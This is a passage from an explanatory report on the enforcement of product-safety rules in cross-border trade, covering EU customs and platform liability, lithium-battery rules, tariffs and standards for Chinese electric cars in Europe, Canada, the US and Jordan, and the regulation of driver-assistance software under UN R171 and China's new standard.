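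The calculation above shows how much easier enforcement is when goods arrive in containers. A seller saves €40,000 on a container of 20,000 unsafe toys and loses €300,000 if customs seizes it, so customs must still inspect 13% of containers to deter the seller, but each inspection now covers 20,000 toys. If all 5.9 billion low-value items of 2025 had come in such containers, inspecting 13% would have meant about 39,000 inspections, a tenth of the number that customs carried out that year. Real shipments are more mixed and a container takes longer to check than a parcel, but deterrence would at least be feasible. According to Kaziukenas, Shein would find it harder than Temu to ship in bulk because it adds so many new designs every day.

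### Platforms as importers

A reform of EU customs law, agreed in March 2026, addresses the lack of a responsible importer. Platforms and sellers will count as the importers of what they sell to Europeans and will be liable if the goods break EU product rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes historic agreement* (2026). They will also have to report each sale to a central database so that customs can act before the parcel arrives. For the most serious breaches, a company may be fined up to 6% of the value of its previous year's imports and have access to its platform restricted, according to a summary published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce.

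The reform raises *L* for a company that has much more to lose than a single seller does. It has also required parcels to carry product identifiers since November 2026, according to Post & Parcel's *ParcelHero* (2026), and customs could in principle use these to connect one refused charger with thousands of identical ones. Whether platforms then screen their sellers will depend on how often the authorities use the new penalties.

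The Commission can already penalise platforms. In May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million under the Digital Services Act for poorly assessing the risks on its platform, not for selling any particular product. Temu had relied on general information about online retail and had seriously underestimated how often its customers came across illegal goods, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). An independent organisation had bought products from Temu for the Commission, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained too much of a restricted chemical or had parts that a child could choke on.

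The one-time fine equals about €1.70 for each of Temu's roughly 116 million monthly EU users in 2025. That is modest, but the law allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and the Commission can impose further payments if Temu does not follow its decision.

Temu responded to the decision with five measures, which the Commission accepted in October 2026. It promised a risk analysis based on its own platform and a study of whether its recommendations help illegal goods spread, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). The French government tried to suspend Shein's marketplace after a scandal over sex dolls resembling children, but a Paris appeal court rejected the attempt in March 2026. The platforms reasonably object to the sampling, since tests of chargers and baby toys reveal little about the clothes that make up much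 of Shein's trade. But this objection does not apply to the chargers and toys themselves, and even the random tests of these found failures in nearly every product from Temu.

All these measures depend on someone noticing the fault. An officer can see a missing label or pull a loose eye off a teddy bear, but would have to hold a long conversation with a chatbot toy to learn what it says to children.

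### Hoverboards

Lithium batteries are in many of the same parcels, but their failures are easy to notice. A faulty cell can overheat, set off the cells next to it and burn down a house. Firefighters record the address and often the product, and the victims can include neighbours who did not buy it.

Hoverboards, the two-wheeled self-balancing boards, were a popular gift in late 2015, and many came from little-known Chinese factories. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission received reports of 52 hoverboard fires in 24 states from the start of December 2015 to mid-February 2016. In Britain, officials examined about 17,000 boards at the border and judged 88% of them unsafe. This sample was also targeted, but it covered one kind of product and many of the boards arriving, so it is better evidence about hoverboards than the French tests are about online shopping.

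Amazon and other retailers responded within weeks, and in December they stopped selling many hoverboard models. In February 2016 the American testing company UL published UL 2272, a standard for testing a hoverboard's battery, charger and drive system together, because a sound battery can still overheat with the wrong charger. Although the standard was voluntary, the Commission told makers, importers and retailers that boards failing it posed an unreasonable fire risk and that it might seize them at the border. In July companies recalled about 500,000 boards.

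Large retailers then had a strong reason to insist on certified hoverboards, much as European importers had insisted on lead-free televisions. This did not affect the boards already in people's homes. In March 2017 two young girls died in a house fire in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, that investigators traced to a hoverboard.

### New York's battery law

Electric bikes and scooters caused the same problem on a larger scale in New York City, where delivery workers depend on them and often charge them in small flats. In March 2023 the city passed a law, effective that September, against selling, leasing or renting e-bikes, e-scooters and their batteries unless an accredited laboratory has certified them to the relevant UL standard. The fire department's figures for lithium-battery fires follow.

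| Year | Fires | Deaths | Deaths per 100 fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 104 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 2022 | 220 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 2023 | 268 | 18 | 6.7 |
| 2024 | 277 | 6 | 2.2 |

Deaths fell by two-thirds in the first full year of the law, but this is weak evidence that the law caused the fall. The number of fires rose slightly, and deaths only returned to their 2022 level. A single fire at an e-bike shop in Chinatown killed four people in June 2023, so one or two deadly fires can change a year's total substantially. The city was also teaching people to charge batteries away from beds and exits, which would reduce deaths without reducing fires.

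The law was unlikely to reduce fires quickly, because it bans the sale of uncertified batteries but not their use, and batteries last for years. It is also a city law, and while inspectors can visit a shop in Queens, a seller who mails a cheap replacement battery from abroad is as hard to reach as the seller of an unsafe toy.

### China's own battery rules

China had even more reason to act. Its fire service recorded about 21,000 e-bike fires in 2023, and in February 2024 a fire that started among parked e-bikes killed 15 people in an apartment building in Nanjing. Two months later the government issued its first mandatory safety standard for e-bike lithium batteries, which includes tests such as overcharging and short-circuiting and took effect in November 2024. A stricter standard for the bikes themselves followed in September 2025. It limits how much plastic they may contain, because plastic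 fuels fires.

These rules, unlike China's version of RoHS, had little to do with foreign markets. The victims and most of the buyers were Chinese. The largest producer tightened its product standard without a California effect, because the failures were too visible to ignore.

Foreign buyers do not automatically get the safer batteries required in China. Under China's standardisation law, sellers and buyers set the technical requirements for exports by contract, so a factory may still export batteries that it could not sell at home. Still, battery makers have more reason than toy makers to produce one safe version for all markets. Chinese people buy tens of millions of e-bikes a year, so many battery makers now produce the safer version in bulk, and a cheaper one for export would need its own cells and production runs. Factories with leftover stock of the old type, however, have an incentive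 to export it, most easily to countries without a battery standard.

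## Electric cars in trade disputes

China's cheap electric cars have led to tariffs, quotas and bans in several large markets. These disputes involve three concerns. One is price, because subsidies may have made the cars cheap and local carmakers lose sales to them. Another is safety, meaning how well a car protects people inside and around it. The third is national security, because a foreign government might use a modern car's cameras, mobile connection and software that its maker can change remotely to spy or to disable cars. Politicians often raise all three in one speech, but each measure usually deals with only one or two.

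| Measure | Main concern | What a maker or importer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on Chinese-made electric cars (2024) | Price | Pay an extra 7.8% to 35.3% |
| EU minimum prices (guidance in 2026) | Price | Promise not to sell below an agreed price |
| Canada's quota (2026) | Price | Get a place in the quota and meet the existing safety rules |
| US connected-vehicle rule (2025) | National security | Avoid certain Chinese and Russian software and hardware |
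| Jordan's import standard (2025) | Safety | Meet one of four foreign rule sets |
| China's export licences (2026) | Reputation and price | Get a licence, with the maker's authorisation |
| US–EU statement on car standards (2025) | Market access | Meet the rules of either side, if it takes effect |

### Duties and minimum prices in Europe

The European Union's duties on battery-electric cars built in China took effect at the end of October 2024, after the European Commission investigated Chinese subsidies such as cheap loans and land. The Commission set a rate for each maker, including 17% for BYD, 35.3% for the state-owned SAIC and 7.8% for Tesla's Shanghai-built cars. Makers pay these on top of the normal 10% duty on cars, which brings the highest total to about 45%. The duties run for five years, according to *European Union pushes ahead with tariffs on EVs made in China* (Paul Tan's Automotive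 News, 2024).

The EU now charges €5,400 in duty on a BYD car worth €20,000 at the border, up from €2,000. The rate depends on the subsidies the Commission found, so a maker pays the same percentage on a car with a five-star crash safety rating as on one with three stars. Every car must still pass the same European approval.

Carmakers can ask to replace the duty with a price undertaking, a promise not to sell below a minimum import price. The Commission published guidance on such offers in January 2026, and in February it accepted one from Volkswagen for the China-built Cupra Tavascan. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the guidance a "soft landing" and said the EU would continue to process offers from individual companies, according to Xinhua's *China-EU consensus on vehicle trade averts escalation of trade frictions* (2026).

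If the minimum price for the €20,000 BYD were €23,400, buyers would pay about as much as under the duty, but the maker would keep the extra €3,400. Because it could not sell for less, it would have a reason to compete on equipment. Similarly, when Japan limited its car exports to the United States in the 1980s, its makers shipped more expensive, better-equipped models. A minimum price might therefore improve safety equipment a little, though makers could just as well spend the money on other features, such as a larger screen.

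The duties did not cover hybrids, and Chinese makers sent more of them. The EU imported 107,000 hybrids from China in 2024 and 302,000 in 2025, according to Xinhua. In October 2026 the two sides agreed to limit this trade, but their accounts of the deal conflict. Brussels claims that China will more than halve its hybrid exports, according to The Irish Times' *EU and China strike deal to curb car exports* (2026). Eyal's *China agrees to cut exports of hybrid cars to Europe* (2026) gives the period as four years. A Chinese spokesperson said that the arrangement builds on the 2025 level and allows exports to grow.

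The two accounts can both be true only if Brussels is measuring the cut from a level higher than that of 2025. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that the deal had prevented "several millions of car exports", according to Popa's *China agrees to curb hybrid car exports to the EU* (2026). At the 2025 rate, China would send only about 1.2 million hybrids in four years, so Šefčovič must have been comparing the deal with a forecast of rapid growth. The European carmakers' association welcomed the agreement as a step towards easing trade tensions, according to CNA's *China agrees to 'moderate' car exports to Europe* (2026).

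Beijing also wants higher export prices. It plans to cut the export tax rebate on electric and other "new energy" vehicles in April 2027 to restrain a price war abroad (Youd, 2026, *China to cut NEV export tax rebate in 2027*).

### Canada's quota

Canada imposed a 100% surtax on Chinese-made electric cars in October 2024. In January 2026, largely because of pressure over farm exports, Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed to let in up to 49,000 of them a year at the normal 6.1% tariff, and China agreed to lower its tariffs on Canadian canola. Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, objected that the cars threatened jobs and could be used for spying, but neither a surtax nor a quota controls what a car's software does.

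The agreement changed the tariff but not the Canada Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. A maker must certify that each car meets them, and the transport ministry can test cars and require makers to correct defects. The standards closely follow American ones, so a car designed for China or Europe usually needs changes. As an invented example, if adapting and certifying a model costs $20 million and the maker can ship 5,000 cars a year under the quota for four years, meeting the standards costs $1,000 per car, which matters for a cheap model. Tesla shipped cars from Shanghai to Canada before the surtax, so it has already paid most of this cost.

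A small quota therefore gives newcomers a reason to ask Canada to accept European approvals instead. If Canada agreed, a price measure would have led to a change in a safety rule, though not necessarily to less safe cars.

### The American ban on Chinese car software

The United States has kept Chinese cars out with a 100% tariff on electric models and, since January 2025, a rule on connected vehicles. The rule, which the Commerce Department wrote for national security reasons, covers the systems that link a car to the outside world, such as mobile and Bluetooth connections, and the software that lets a car drive itself. From model year 2027, carmakers may not use such software from companies with a sufficient link to China or Russia, and makers under Chinese control may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there. The software ban extends to connection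 hardware from model year 2030.

The rule excludes cars based on which company supplied their software, without testing what the software does. It does not cover brakes or airbags. If two cars ran identical code, the rule would exclude the one whose code came from a Chinese company. In this respect it resembles the process measures that are suspect under trade law, such as a ban on steel made in a polluting furnace.

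The European Union handles part of the same risk through product approval. Since July 2024, the maker of any new car sold there, whatever its nationality, has needed an audited system for managing cyberattacks. Several Chinese makers meet this requirement. Supporters of the American ban argue that an audit covers outside hackers but not a maker whose own government orders it to misuse a software update. Whether that risk justifies a ban depends on how likely such an order is, which crash tests and software audits cannot show. The ban also has a drawback for safety, because it keeps out cheap cars that earn five stars in European safety tests along with the poor ones.

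### Jordan's import standard

Jordan tightened its safety rule itself. Its electric car imports rose from 4,015 in 2019 to 60,736 in 2024, according to the German development agency GIZ (2025). In 2025, 42,348 of the 48,413 electric cars it imported, or 87%, were Chinese, according to AmmanNet's *China Captures 87% of Jordan's Electric Vehicle Market in 2025* (2026). Many come through the Zarqa Free Zone, a customs area where traders store cars before clearing them for sale in Jordan or sending them on to Iraq and Syria.

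Some traders bought cars in China without the makers' approval. Jordan's association of car dealers and parts traders asked the government to stop this trade after the United Arab Emirates had temporarily halted imports of Chinese-made Volkswagen electric cars. Manufacturers gave no warranty on such cars and did not have to supply original parts, software updates or recalls, according to Jordan News' *Association calls on gov't to halt unregulated car imports*. The dealers were protecting their own sales as well as their customers. In Vogel's theory, exporters lobby for stricter rules. Jordan had hardly any car exporters, but its official importers had a similar interest.

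Jordan's national standards body had required conformity documents for new electric cars since 2024, according to Jordan News' *Standards Authority Clarifies Procedures for New Vehicles*. But the government had granted exemptions. In June 2025 the cabinet adopted new rules for all passenger cars, which were expected to cancel about 50,000 exemptions for non-compliant electric cars (Zawya, 2025). That is nearly as many as Jordan imported in a year. Jihad Abu Nasser, a representative of the free-zone traders, told Xinhua that all cars from China met the approved specifications, but that is hard to reconcile with so many exemptions.

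The rules took effect at the start of November 2025. Every imported passenger car must meet European, American, Gulf or Saudi requirements. Electric cars may be no more than three years old, and importers may not bring in cars written off in their country of origin after a fire, flood or serious crash.

*مسودة فحص المركبات* (2026), an article from the Jordanian news site Khaberni, explains how Jordan checks imported cars. An importer submits a certificate for each model, and the standards body approves or rejects it. The importer can then bring in any number of cars of that model, and inspectors check one of them against the approved documents. In September 2026 the standards body proposed charging 100 dinars (about $140) for each model and 30 dinars for the inspection. An importer who brings in 100 cars of one model in a single shipment would pay 1.30 dinars a car.

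Jordan can run such a cheap system because other authorities have done the testing. It has accepted certificates from the Gulf countries' joint standards organisation since November 2025, and its officials visited the organisation's headquarters in Riyadh that month to learn how to verify them, according to GSO (2025). The Gulf rules for electric cars include a check on electrical insulation after exposure to water. But importers can choose whichever of the four rule sets is cheapest to meet, so buyers can count only on the least demanding one.

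Chinese makers already build cars for Europe and the Gulf, so they can sell legally in Jordan without designing a new version. A market of about 50,000 electric cars a year would probably be too small to persuade them to design one for Jordan. A dealers' representative told Petra, the state news agency, that electric cars meeting European and Gulf standards were widely available.

### Why electric imports fell

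Clearances of electric cars at Zarqa fell by about 86% in the first five months of 2026, according to The Jordan Times (2026). The table compares the same months of 2025 and 2026 by engine type and includes the cabinet's June 2025 change in tax rates.

| Engine | Jan–May 2025 | Jan–May 2026 | Change | Tax before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric | 13,739 | 1,953 | −86% | Special tax due to rise to as much as 55%; now a flat 27% |
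| Hybrid | 5,662 | 1,950 | −66% | 60% to 39% |
| Diesel | 1,979 | 1,812 | −8% | Not given |
| Petrol | 2,311 | 2,499 | +8% | 71% to 51% |

Amer Jayyousi, of the free-zone investors' association, blamed the import standard, saying it had disrupted supplies from China, Canada and South Korea and stopped written-off cars from coming in from North America. But his members lost business because of the rule, and several other things changed in the same months.

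Stockpiling was probably the largest of them. The government announced the rules four months ahead, and the head of customs urged traders to clear non-compliant cars before the deadline. The Zarqa office opened on two extra Fridays, according to Jordan News' *Customs Department Urges Citizens and Traders to Clear Vehicles* (2025). The Jordan Times reported that traders were clearing around 900 vehicles a day. Nine days at that rate would roughly equal the total for January to May 2026. Traders had the most reason to rush through cars that could not meet the standard, so the notice period brought in a wave of the cars that the rule was meant to stop.

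Registrations followed the same pattern. Jordan's association of official car dealers counted 13,364 newly registered vehicles in October 2025, more than three times the number in a normal month of 2024, according to خبرني's *جمعية وكلاء وموزعين السيارات الأردنيين* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Jordanians registered about 18,800 vehicles, while customs cleared only 11,473, according to خبرني's *الجمارك* (2026). Many of the cars registered in 2026 had probably cleared customs during the rush.

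Combining the rush and the slump gives a fairer estimate of the fall. Customs cleared 19,773 electric cars in the first half of 2025. If the 2025 total of 48,413 counts cars in the same way, about 28,600 more cleared in the second half. Only 3,098 cleared in the first half of 2026, which brings the total for the twelve months from July 2025 to about 31,700. That is 48% below the 2024 total and 20% below the annual pace of the first half of 2025.

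Neither period is a typical baseline. Late 2024 was unusually busy because a temporary tax cut, due to end that December, led traders to clear some 11,000 electric cars, according to Zawya. Early 2025 was unusually quiet, partly because of that rush and partly because a higher tax had begun. Electric clearances in the first four months of 2025 were already 39% lower than a year before, according to The Jordan Times' *Clearance on hybrid vehicles rises by 27% in first third of 2025* (2025). A lasting fall of between a fifth and a half seems a reasonable estimate. It could be larger if many cars from the rush were still unsold in June 2026.

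Taxes explain some of the remaining fall. The cabinet's decision cut the price with tax of a petrol car that costs 10,000 dinars before tax by about 12%, from 17,100 to 15,100 dinars. It cut the price of electric cars by less, if at all. Only the special tax had applied to electric cars, but the cabinet now added the 16% sales tax that already applied to petrol cars, according to Petra's *Gov't source says no change to vehicle tax regime* (2025). Petra does not specify whether the new 27% rate includes the sales tax. If it does not, the total is at least 43%, compared with the 40% special tax that normally applied to mid-priced electric cars in late 2024. The change therefore favoured petrol cars, and the electric share of registrations fell from 48.4% to 34.8%.

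But taxes cannot explain why clearances of hybrids dropped by two-thirds, since their price with tax fell by about 13%. Stockpiling and the standard, which bans written-off cars, are more likely causes. Petrol cars had to meet the same standard and sold slightly better than before, which suggests that it did little harm where compliant cars were easy to find.

The market as a whole recovered. The official dealers counted 33,763 registrations in the first nine months of 2026, only 1.6% fewer than in the same months of 2024, and the number of brands on sale rose from 114 to 116. These dealers benefited from the rule and have as much reason to play down its drawbacks as Jayyousi has to stress them. Neither their figures nor the count of cleared cars shows whether the newer cars protect people better.

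### China's export licences

Since 1 January 2026, China has required a government licence to export battery-electric passenger cars, as it already did for petrol and hybrid cars. The aim was to stop unofficial traders from damaging the reputation of Chinese brands. These traders would buy a new car in China, register it there and export it as "used" with no mileage.

Jordan News' *China Bans Export of New Cars to Non-Authorized Dealers* (2025) explains how the new rules close this route. A car registered for less than 180 days now counts as new, and a trader can export it only to a dealer the manufacturer has approved. An older car needs a manufacturer-stamped document naming the destination country and the service centres there. In effect, a carmaker can block exports of its recent cars to any country where it has no service network.

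The licences help with the problem Jordanian dealers complained about, since an official dealer can arrange recalls and software updates. But they don't set a level of crash protection, so a maker can still send a car without curtain airbags to an approved dealer in a country that does not require them. The licences may even make it easier to sell different versions in different markets, because traders can no longer undercut an official dealer by importing a version meant for another market. Jordan News expects less price competition as a result.

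China's licences also make the Jordanian figures harder to interpret, because they began just before the slump in clearances. Re-exports from Zarqa, which do not have to meet Jordan's standard, fell by 59% in the same five months. Jayyousi attributed this to Iraqi and Syrian buyers importing directly from the countries of origin. The licences may also have cut off some of the cars that traders used to send through Zarqa.

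### Pressure for weaker rules

Since then, the free-zone traders have been pressing Jordan's government to reconsider. Mohammad Bustanji, a member of parliament who heads the investors' commission, complained in December 2026 of eight decisions on cars in one year. Ammon News' *Bustanji* quotes him as saying that business at the zones' inspection and repair centres, which employ 2,000 to 3,000 people, had fallen by about 95%. He wanted the rules to distinguish between new and used cars. The race-to-the-bottom argument predicts this kind of lobbying, but from manufacturers instead of importers.

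So far the government has conceded little. In October 2026 it exempted foreign investors who had become Jordanian citizens from conformity assessment for personal cars they had already brought in under temporary permits. The investment ministry, customs and the standards body all recommended the exemption (Tamimi, 2026, *الحكومة تسمح بجمركة مركبات مستثمرين أُدخلت مؤقتا واستثنائها من متطلبات المطابقة*). Strictly speaking, the exemption lowers the rule, but it covers only cars that were in the country before 4 October.

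Jordan may also gain vehicle exporters of its own. In November the cabinet adopted rules for tax breaks on vehicle assembly, including ten more years of reduced income tax for projects that export, according to Ammon News' *Cabinet adopts implementation rules for vehicle manufacturing*. Assemblers that sell abroad would have reason to want Jordan's standard to match those of the countries they export to.

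The largest potential cut to a safety rule in these disputes would come from mutual recognition of car standards between the United States and the European Union, not from cheap Chinese cars. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the two said they intended to "accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars. Under full mutual recognition, a company could sell an American pickup in Europe without meeting European rules, and a European car in America without meeting American ones. The statement did not itself change any car regulation.

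The European rules are stricter on preventing crashes and protecting people outside the car. New cars there must have automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping and a system that warns drivers when they are speeding, and their bonnets must pass tests for pedestrian head injuries. American law required none of these when the two sides made the statement, although a rule on automatic braking was due to start in 2029. American rules are stricter in other areas, such as frontal crash tests, which include dummies without seatbelts.

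The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group in Brussels, and other safety organisations objected that recognition would let in heavier vehicles that are more dangerous to pedestrians and cyclists. They noted that road deaths have fallen in Europe since 2010 but risen in the United States. The comparison is suggestive, but vehicle rules are only one cause of the difference, since Americans also drive further and on faster roads. The stronger argument is that a manufacturer that could choose between two sets of rules would leave out whatever the easier set did not require, unless buyers wanted it or it was needed for a good safety rating.

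Washington pressed for recognition of its car standards because it wanted Europeans to buy more American cars, and it had tariffs to bargain with. The same statement promised to cut the American duty on European cars from 27.5% to 15%. Jordan also accepts American standards, but this raised the minimum there because the government had been exempting tens of thousands of cars from any standard. Accepting them in Europe would lower the minimum, because every mass-market car there already has to meet stricter pedestrian and braking rules.

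## Driver-assistance software in exported cars

Jordan's inspectors compare one imported car of each model with its approved documents. They would struggle to check driver-assistance software this way, because two cars that look identical can run different software. Driver assistance steers the car while also controlling its speed and its distance from the car ahead. Some systems also change lanes or follow a navigation route through junctions. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, which means the driver stays responsible and must watch the road throughout.

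Carmakers have several reasons to vary the software by country. Road signs and lane markings differ, some functions need detailed maps that cover only certain countries, and laws differ on whether drivers may let go of the wheel. A maker can use a setting to switch a function on in one country and off in another, and can change that setting later with an over-the-air update, sent through the car's mobile connection.

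### The United Nations regulation

UN Regulation No. 171, or R171, covers driver control assistance systems (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 171*, 2024). It took effect on 22 September 2024, and 61 parties to a UN agreement on vehicle approval apply it, according to the vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs (*UN R171*, 2025). A maker submits a model to the approval authority of one party, and the others accept the result.

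R171 has tightened the supervision of drivers. Under R79, an older UN regulation on steering, a system could let a driver keep both hands off the wheel for a minute before it switched off. Under R171, it must prompt the driver after 5 seconds, or after 10 if it detects that the driver is watching the road. A driver who looks away must also get a warning within 5 seconds.

But R171 has also widened what the car may do. One revision lets the system start manoeuvres itself and skip some of the prompts to hold the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024). Since it took effect in September 2025, drivers in countries that apply it may take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Another revision, adopted in June 2026, covers manoeuvres that the system starts on other roads. It also requires makers to monitor cars in use and report safety-critical events to the authorities.

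GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records a meeting at which Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but feared that driver assistance was coming too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the drafting group replied that each revision added new uses and did not correct safety faults. The chair said that safety data from any delegation would be welcome, which suggests that the group had little.

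### China's standard and the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, killing the driver and two passengers. According to Xiaomi, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with its navigation assistance on when it approached roadworks, and it warned the driver only seconds before it hit a concrete barrier. Yicai Global's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* attributes the crash to the driver's misuse of the system but adds that it raised public doubts about exaggerated advertising.

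Carmakers had been selling driver assistance under labels such as "Level 2++", according to Caixin Global's *China's Autonomous Driving Race Shifts From Hype to High Stakes* (2026). China's industry ministry clamped down on such marketing before it published a draft mandatory safety standard in September 2025, according to Sagathevan's *China Moves to Tighten Rules on L2 Driving Assistance* (2025).

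The drafters' official notes show that work on the standard began in January 2024, before the crash, and that the team spent that February to April checking which clauses of R171 a laboratory could test. The draft adopted R171's warning times unchanged, along with the rule that a system must lock itself for 30 minutes after repeated driver inattention. China does not belong to the UN agreement behind R171, so this is a clear case of a rule spreading through lawmaking.

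China then went further than the UN. Its draft does not let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. At every start, the car must use a login or a biometric check to confirm that the driver has completed training. The car must also record data for crash investigators. Laboratories run most of the track tests at the highest speed the driver can set, and the system must then complete 72 hours on real roads for each type of road it can use. One track test places roadworks in the car's path by day and, if the system works in the dark, again at night. The Xiaomi met this kind of hazard, though the notes cite typical accidents in general, not that crash.

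The warning times are still generous at motorway speeds. In the draft, a driver who looks away gets a prompt within 5 seconds, a stronger one within 8 and a demand to take control within 13. If the driver does not react, the car must begin to stop within 23 seconds. At 120 km/h, the car can cover about 170 metres before the first prompt and 770 metres before it intervenes.

China issued the final standard in mid-2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. About 70% of new passenger cars in China now have combined driver-assistance systems, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. Li's *China mandates safety rules for driver-assist systems as adoption hits 70%* (2026) describes the rules as stricter than the international ones. New models get 13 months to meet every requirement and models already approved get 25,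 according to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*. BYD, Xiaomi, Tesla's Shanghai company, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and the parts supplier Bosch helped write the standard, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026). Exporters with experience of R171 therefore had a say in the Chinese rule.

The standard also ends the practice of selling unfinished software and fixing its safety flaws later through over-the-air updates, according to Caixin Global. Makers must now get their systems certified before mass production, and queues are growing because only five institutions can certify them. The advertising limits have also continued. Internet Info Agency's *China Mandates Two L2 ADAS National Standards, Phased Implementation from 2027* (2026) reports that the new requirements cover promotional claims. *Chinese Automated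 Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, describes an enforcement drive that began in August 2026 and checks whether marketing matches what the cars can do. In September, China's highest court issued guidance on remedies for misleading claims.

### Recalls and reports in the United States

The United States has no safety standard specifically for Level 2 systems. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) explains that makers certify their own cars there, whereas Chinese authorities must approve each model before sale. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration acts mostly after problems occur. Since 2021 it has required makers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was running, although it narrowed this requirement in 2025.

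The US regulator can also press for a recall. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot did too little to prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was an over-the-air update that added warnings, and four months later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether it was good enough. Recalls deal with problems that appear on real roads, which track tests can't fully anticipate. But this approach works only after people have crashed, and the regulator needs the power to demand data from the maker. It has little bearing on Chinese cars for now, because the connected-vehicle rule keeps them out of the US market.

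| | UN R171 (2025 revision) | China (September 2025 draft) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2024, revised September 2025 | January 2027, in stages to 2029 | No specific standard; crash reports since 2021 |
| Check before sale | Approval authority | Accredited laboratory and state approval | Maker certifies its own car |
| Hands off on motorways | Allowed up to 130 km/h | Not allowed | No federal limit |
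| First warning when the driver looks away | Within 5 seconds | Within 5 seconds | No federal limit |
| Lock-out after repeated inattention | 30 minutes | At least 30 minutes | None required |

### The BYD Atto 3

The Atto 3, an electric SUV from BYD, earned five stars in Euro NCAP's crash tests in 2022. In October 2024 Euro NCAP graded its driver assistance separately and gave it the programme's first "Not Recommended" rating. Euro NCAP told Auto Express that the crash rating at the time considered only whether a car had such systems, not how well they worked in the assisted-driving tests.

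In Euro NCAP's tests, the driver-assistance system in BYD's Atto 3 responded poorly when the car approached other cars or motorcycles, and it did too little when the driver stopped responding. It scored zero for driver monitoring, according to Reuters' *Euro NCAP snubs BYD's Atto 3 driver assistance system* (2024). In the same round, Euro NCAP rated the BMW i5 and the Mercedes-Benz C-Class "Very Good" and the Volkswagen ID.7 and Volvo EC40 "Good". BYD declined to comment to Auto Express but told Euro NCAP that its newer models had more advanced systems.

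Eleven months later, Euro NCAP (2025) published new grades. BYD had written an over-the-air update for the older cars and fitted the 2025 model with a Bosch system instead of a Veoneer one.

| Version | Assistance competence | Safety backup | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 model, original software | 55% | 35% | Not Recommended |
| 2022 model, updated | 60% | 72% | Moderate |
| 2025 model, new system | 67% | 80% | Good |

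The score for safety backup, which covers what happens when the driver or a sensor fails, rose by 37 points without a change of supplier. The new Bosch system added only 8. Most of the weakness therefore lay in software that BYD could have improved earlier. According to Euro NCAP, the updated car makes a controlled stop if the driver does not respond, and it switches assistance off when something blocks the radar or camera. It still does not reliably detect hands on the wheel, and it mistakes some temporary speed limits for ordinary ones.

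The rating had no legal force, as with the Tiggo 7's airbag, but BYD still fixed the problem. The "Moderate" grade applies only to cars with one software version, so an owner who never installs the update still has the car that Euro NCAP advised against. The case also complicates China's objection to over-the-air fixes. A maker can use updates to sell an unfinished product, but without them the cars already on the road would have kept their faults.

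It is unclear whether BYD sent the improved software to cars outside Europe. The company sells the Atto 3 in Australia, Thailand and South Africa, among other countries, but Euro NCAP's grades cover only European cars. An owner in Melbourne could compare version numbers, but a regional version may include the same improvements under a different number. BYD had already paid to develop the update, which makes a wider release cheap, but it would still have had to test the software with local signs and roads.

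Tesla's recall is a partial precedent. In January 2024, less than a month after the American recall, China's market regulator announced a similar one for about 1.6 million Teslas there, also through a software update. The fix reached China quickly, but China's regulator had the power to demand it.

### Do makers sell separate versions?

If a second version of the software costs almost nothing, as assumed in the earlier calculation, makers should sell different versions wherever rules or buyers differ. Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, fits this prediction. American drivers got it in 2021, while British drivers of the same electric Mustang Mach-E had to wait until the government approved it for motorways in April 2023. The R171 revision and the Chinese draft now also encourage makers to sell different versions. A maker could sell one cautious version in both Europe and China, since R171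 permits hands-free driving without requiring it, but would then give up a feature that European buyers may pay for.

The South African Tiggo 7 Pro also fits the prediction, since its emergency braking and lane assistance are optional. Some of the difference from European cars probably comes from leaving out sensors, which cost money on every car. But Volkswagen fits emergency braking to the Tiguan in every market, so a maker may keep a feature standard even when varying it would cost little.

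Safety ratings cannot easily settle the question because they can conflict. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tests how well a system keeps its driver attentive, following its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024). In its first round of tests, it rated 11 of 14 systems poor, including the one in the Mercedes-Benz C-Class. Later that year, Euro NCAP gave the C-Class its top grade for driver assistance. The American car may have had different software, or the two tests may use different criteria.

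The strictest market gets the most airbags, but it may get the fewest driver-assistance functions and the most warnings. Many drivers find the warnings annoying, so a version that warns them less often could sell better where the law allows it. Makers therefore have a reason to relax driver monitoring in markets with looser rules, even when the stricter setting costs nothing extra. There is good evidence that makers vary functions that drivers want, such as hands-free driving, between markets. For driver monitoring, this is still mostly a prediction, and a simple test would be to time the first warning in the same model in several countries.

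Hardware requirements may limit how much versions of a car differ between markets. The EU has required a driver distraction warning on all new cars and vans since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), and China's standard requires systems to detect when a driver looks away. Makers that sell in both places now need sensors that follow the driver's gaze. They could still leave the sensors out of cars for other markets, as Chery does with curtain airbags, or install them and leave the warnings off.

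### Importing countries with no rule

Where a country has no rule for this software, the maker decides how long a driver may look away before the car warns them. Exported cars, like exported batteries, need not meet China's standards, so a factory can export a car whose warnings come too late to meet them. Cars that traders import without the maker's approval, like those Jordan's dealers complained about, may get no software updates.

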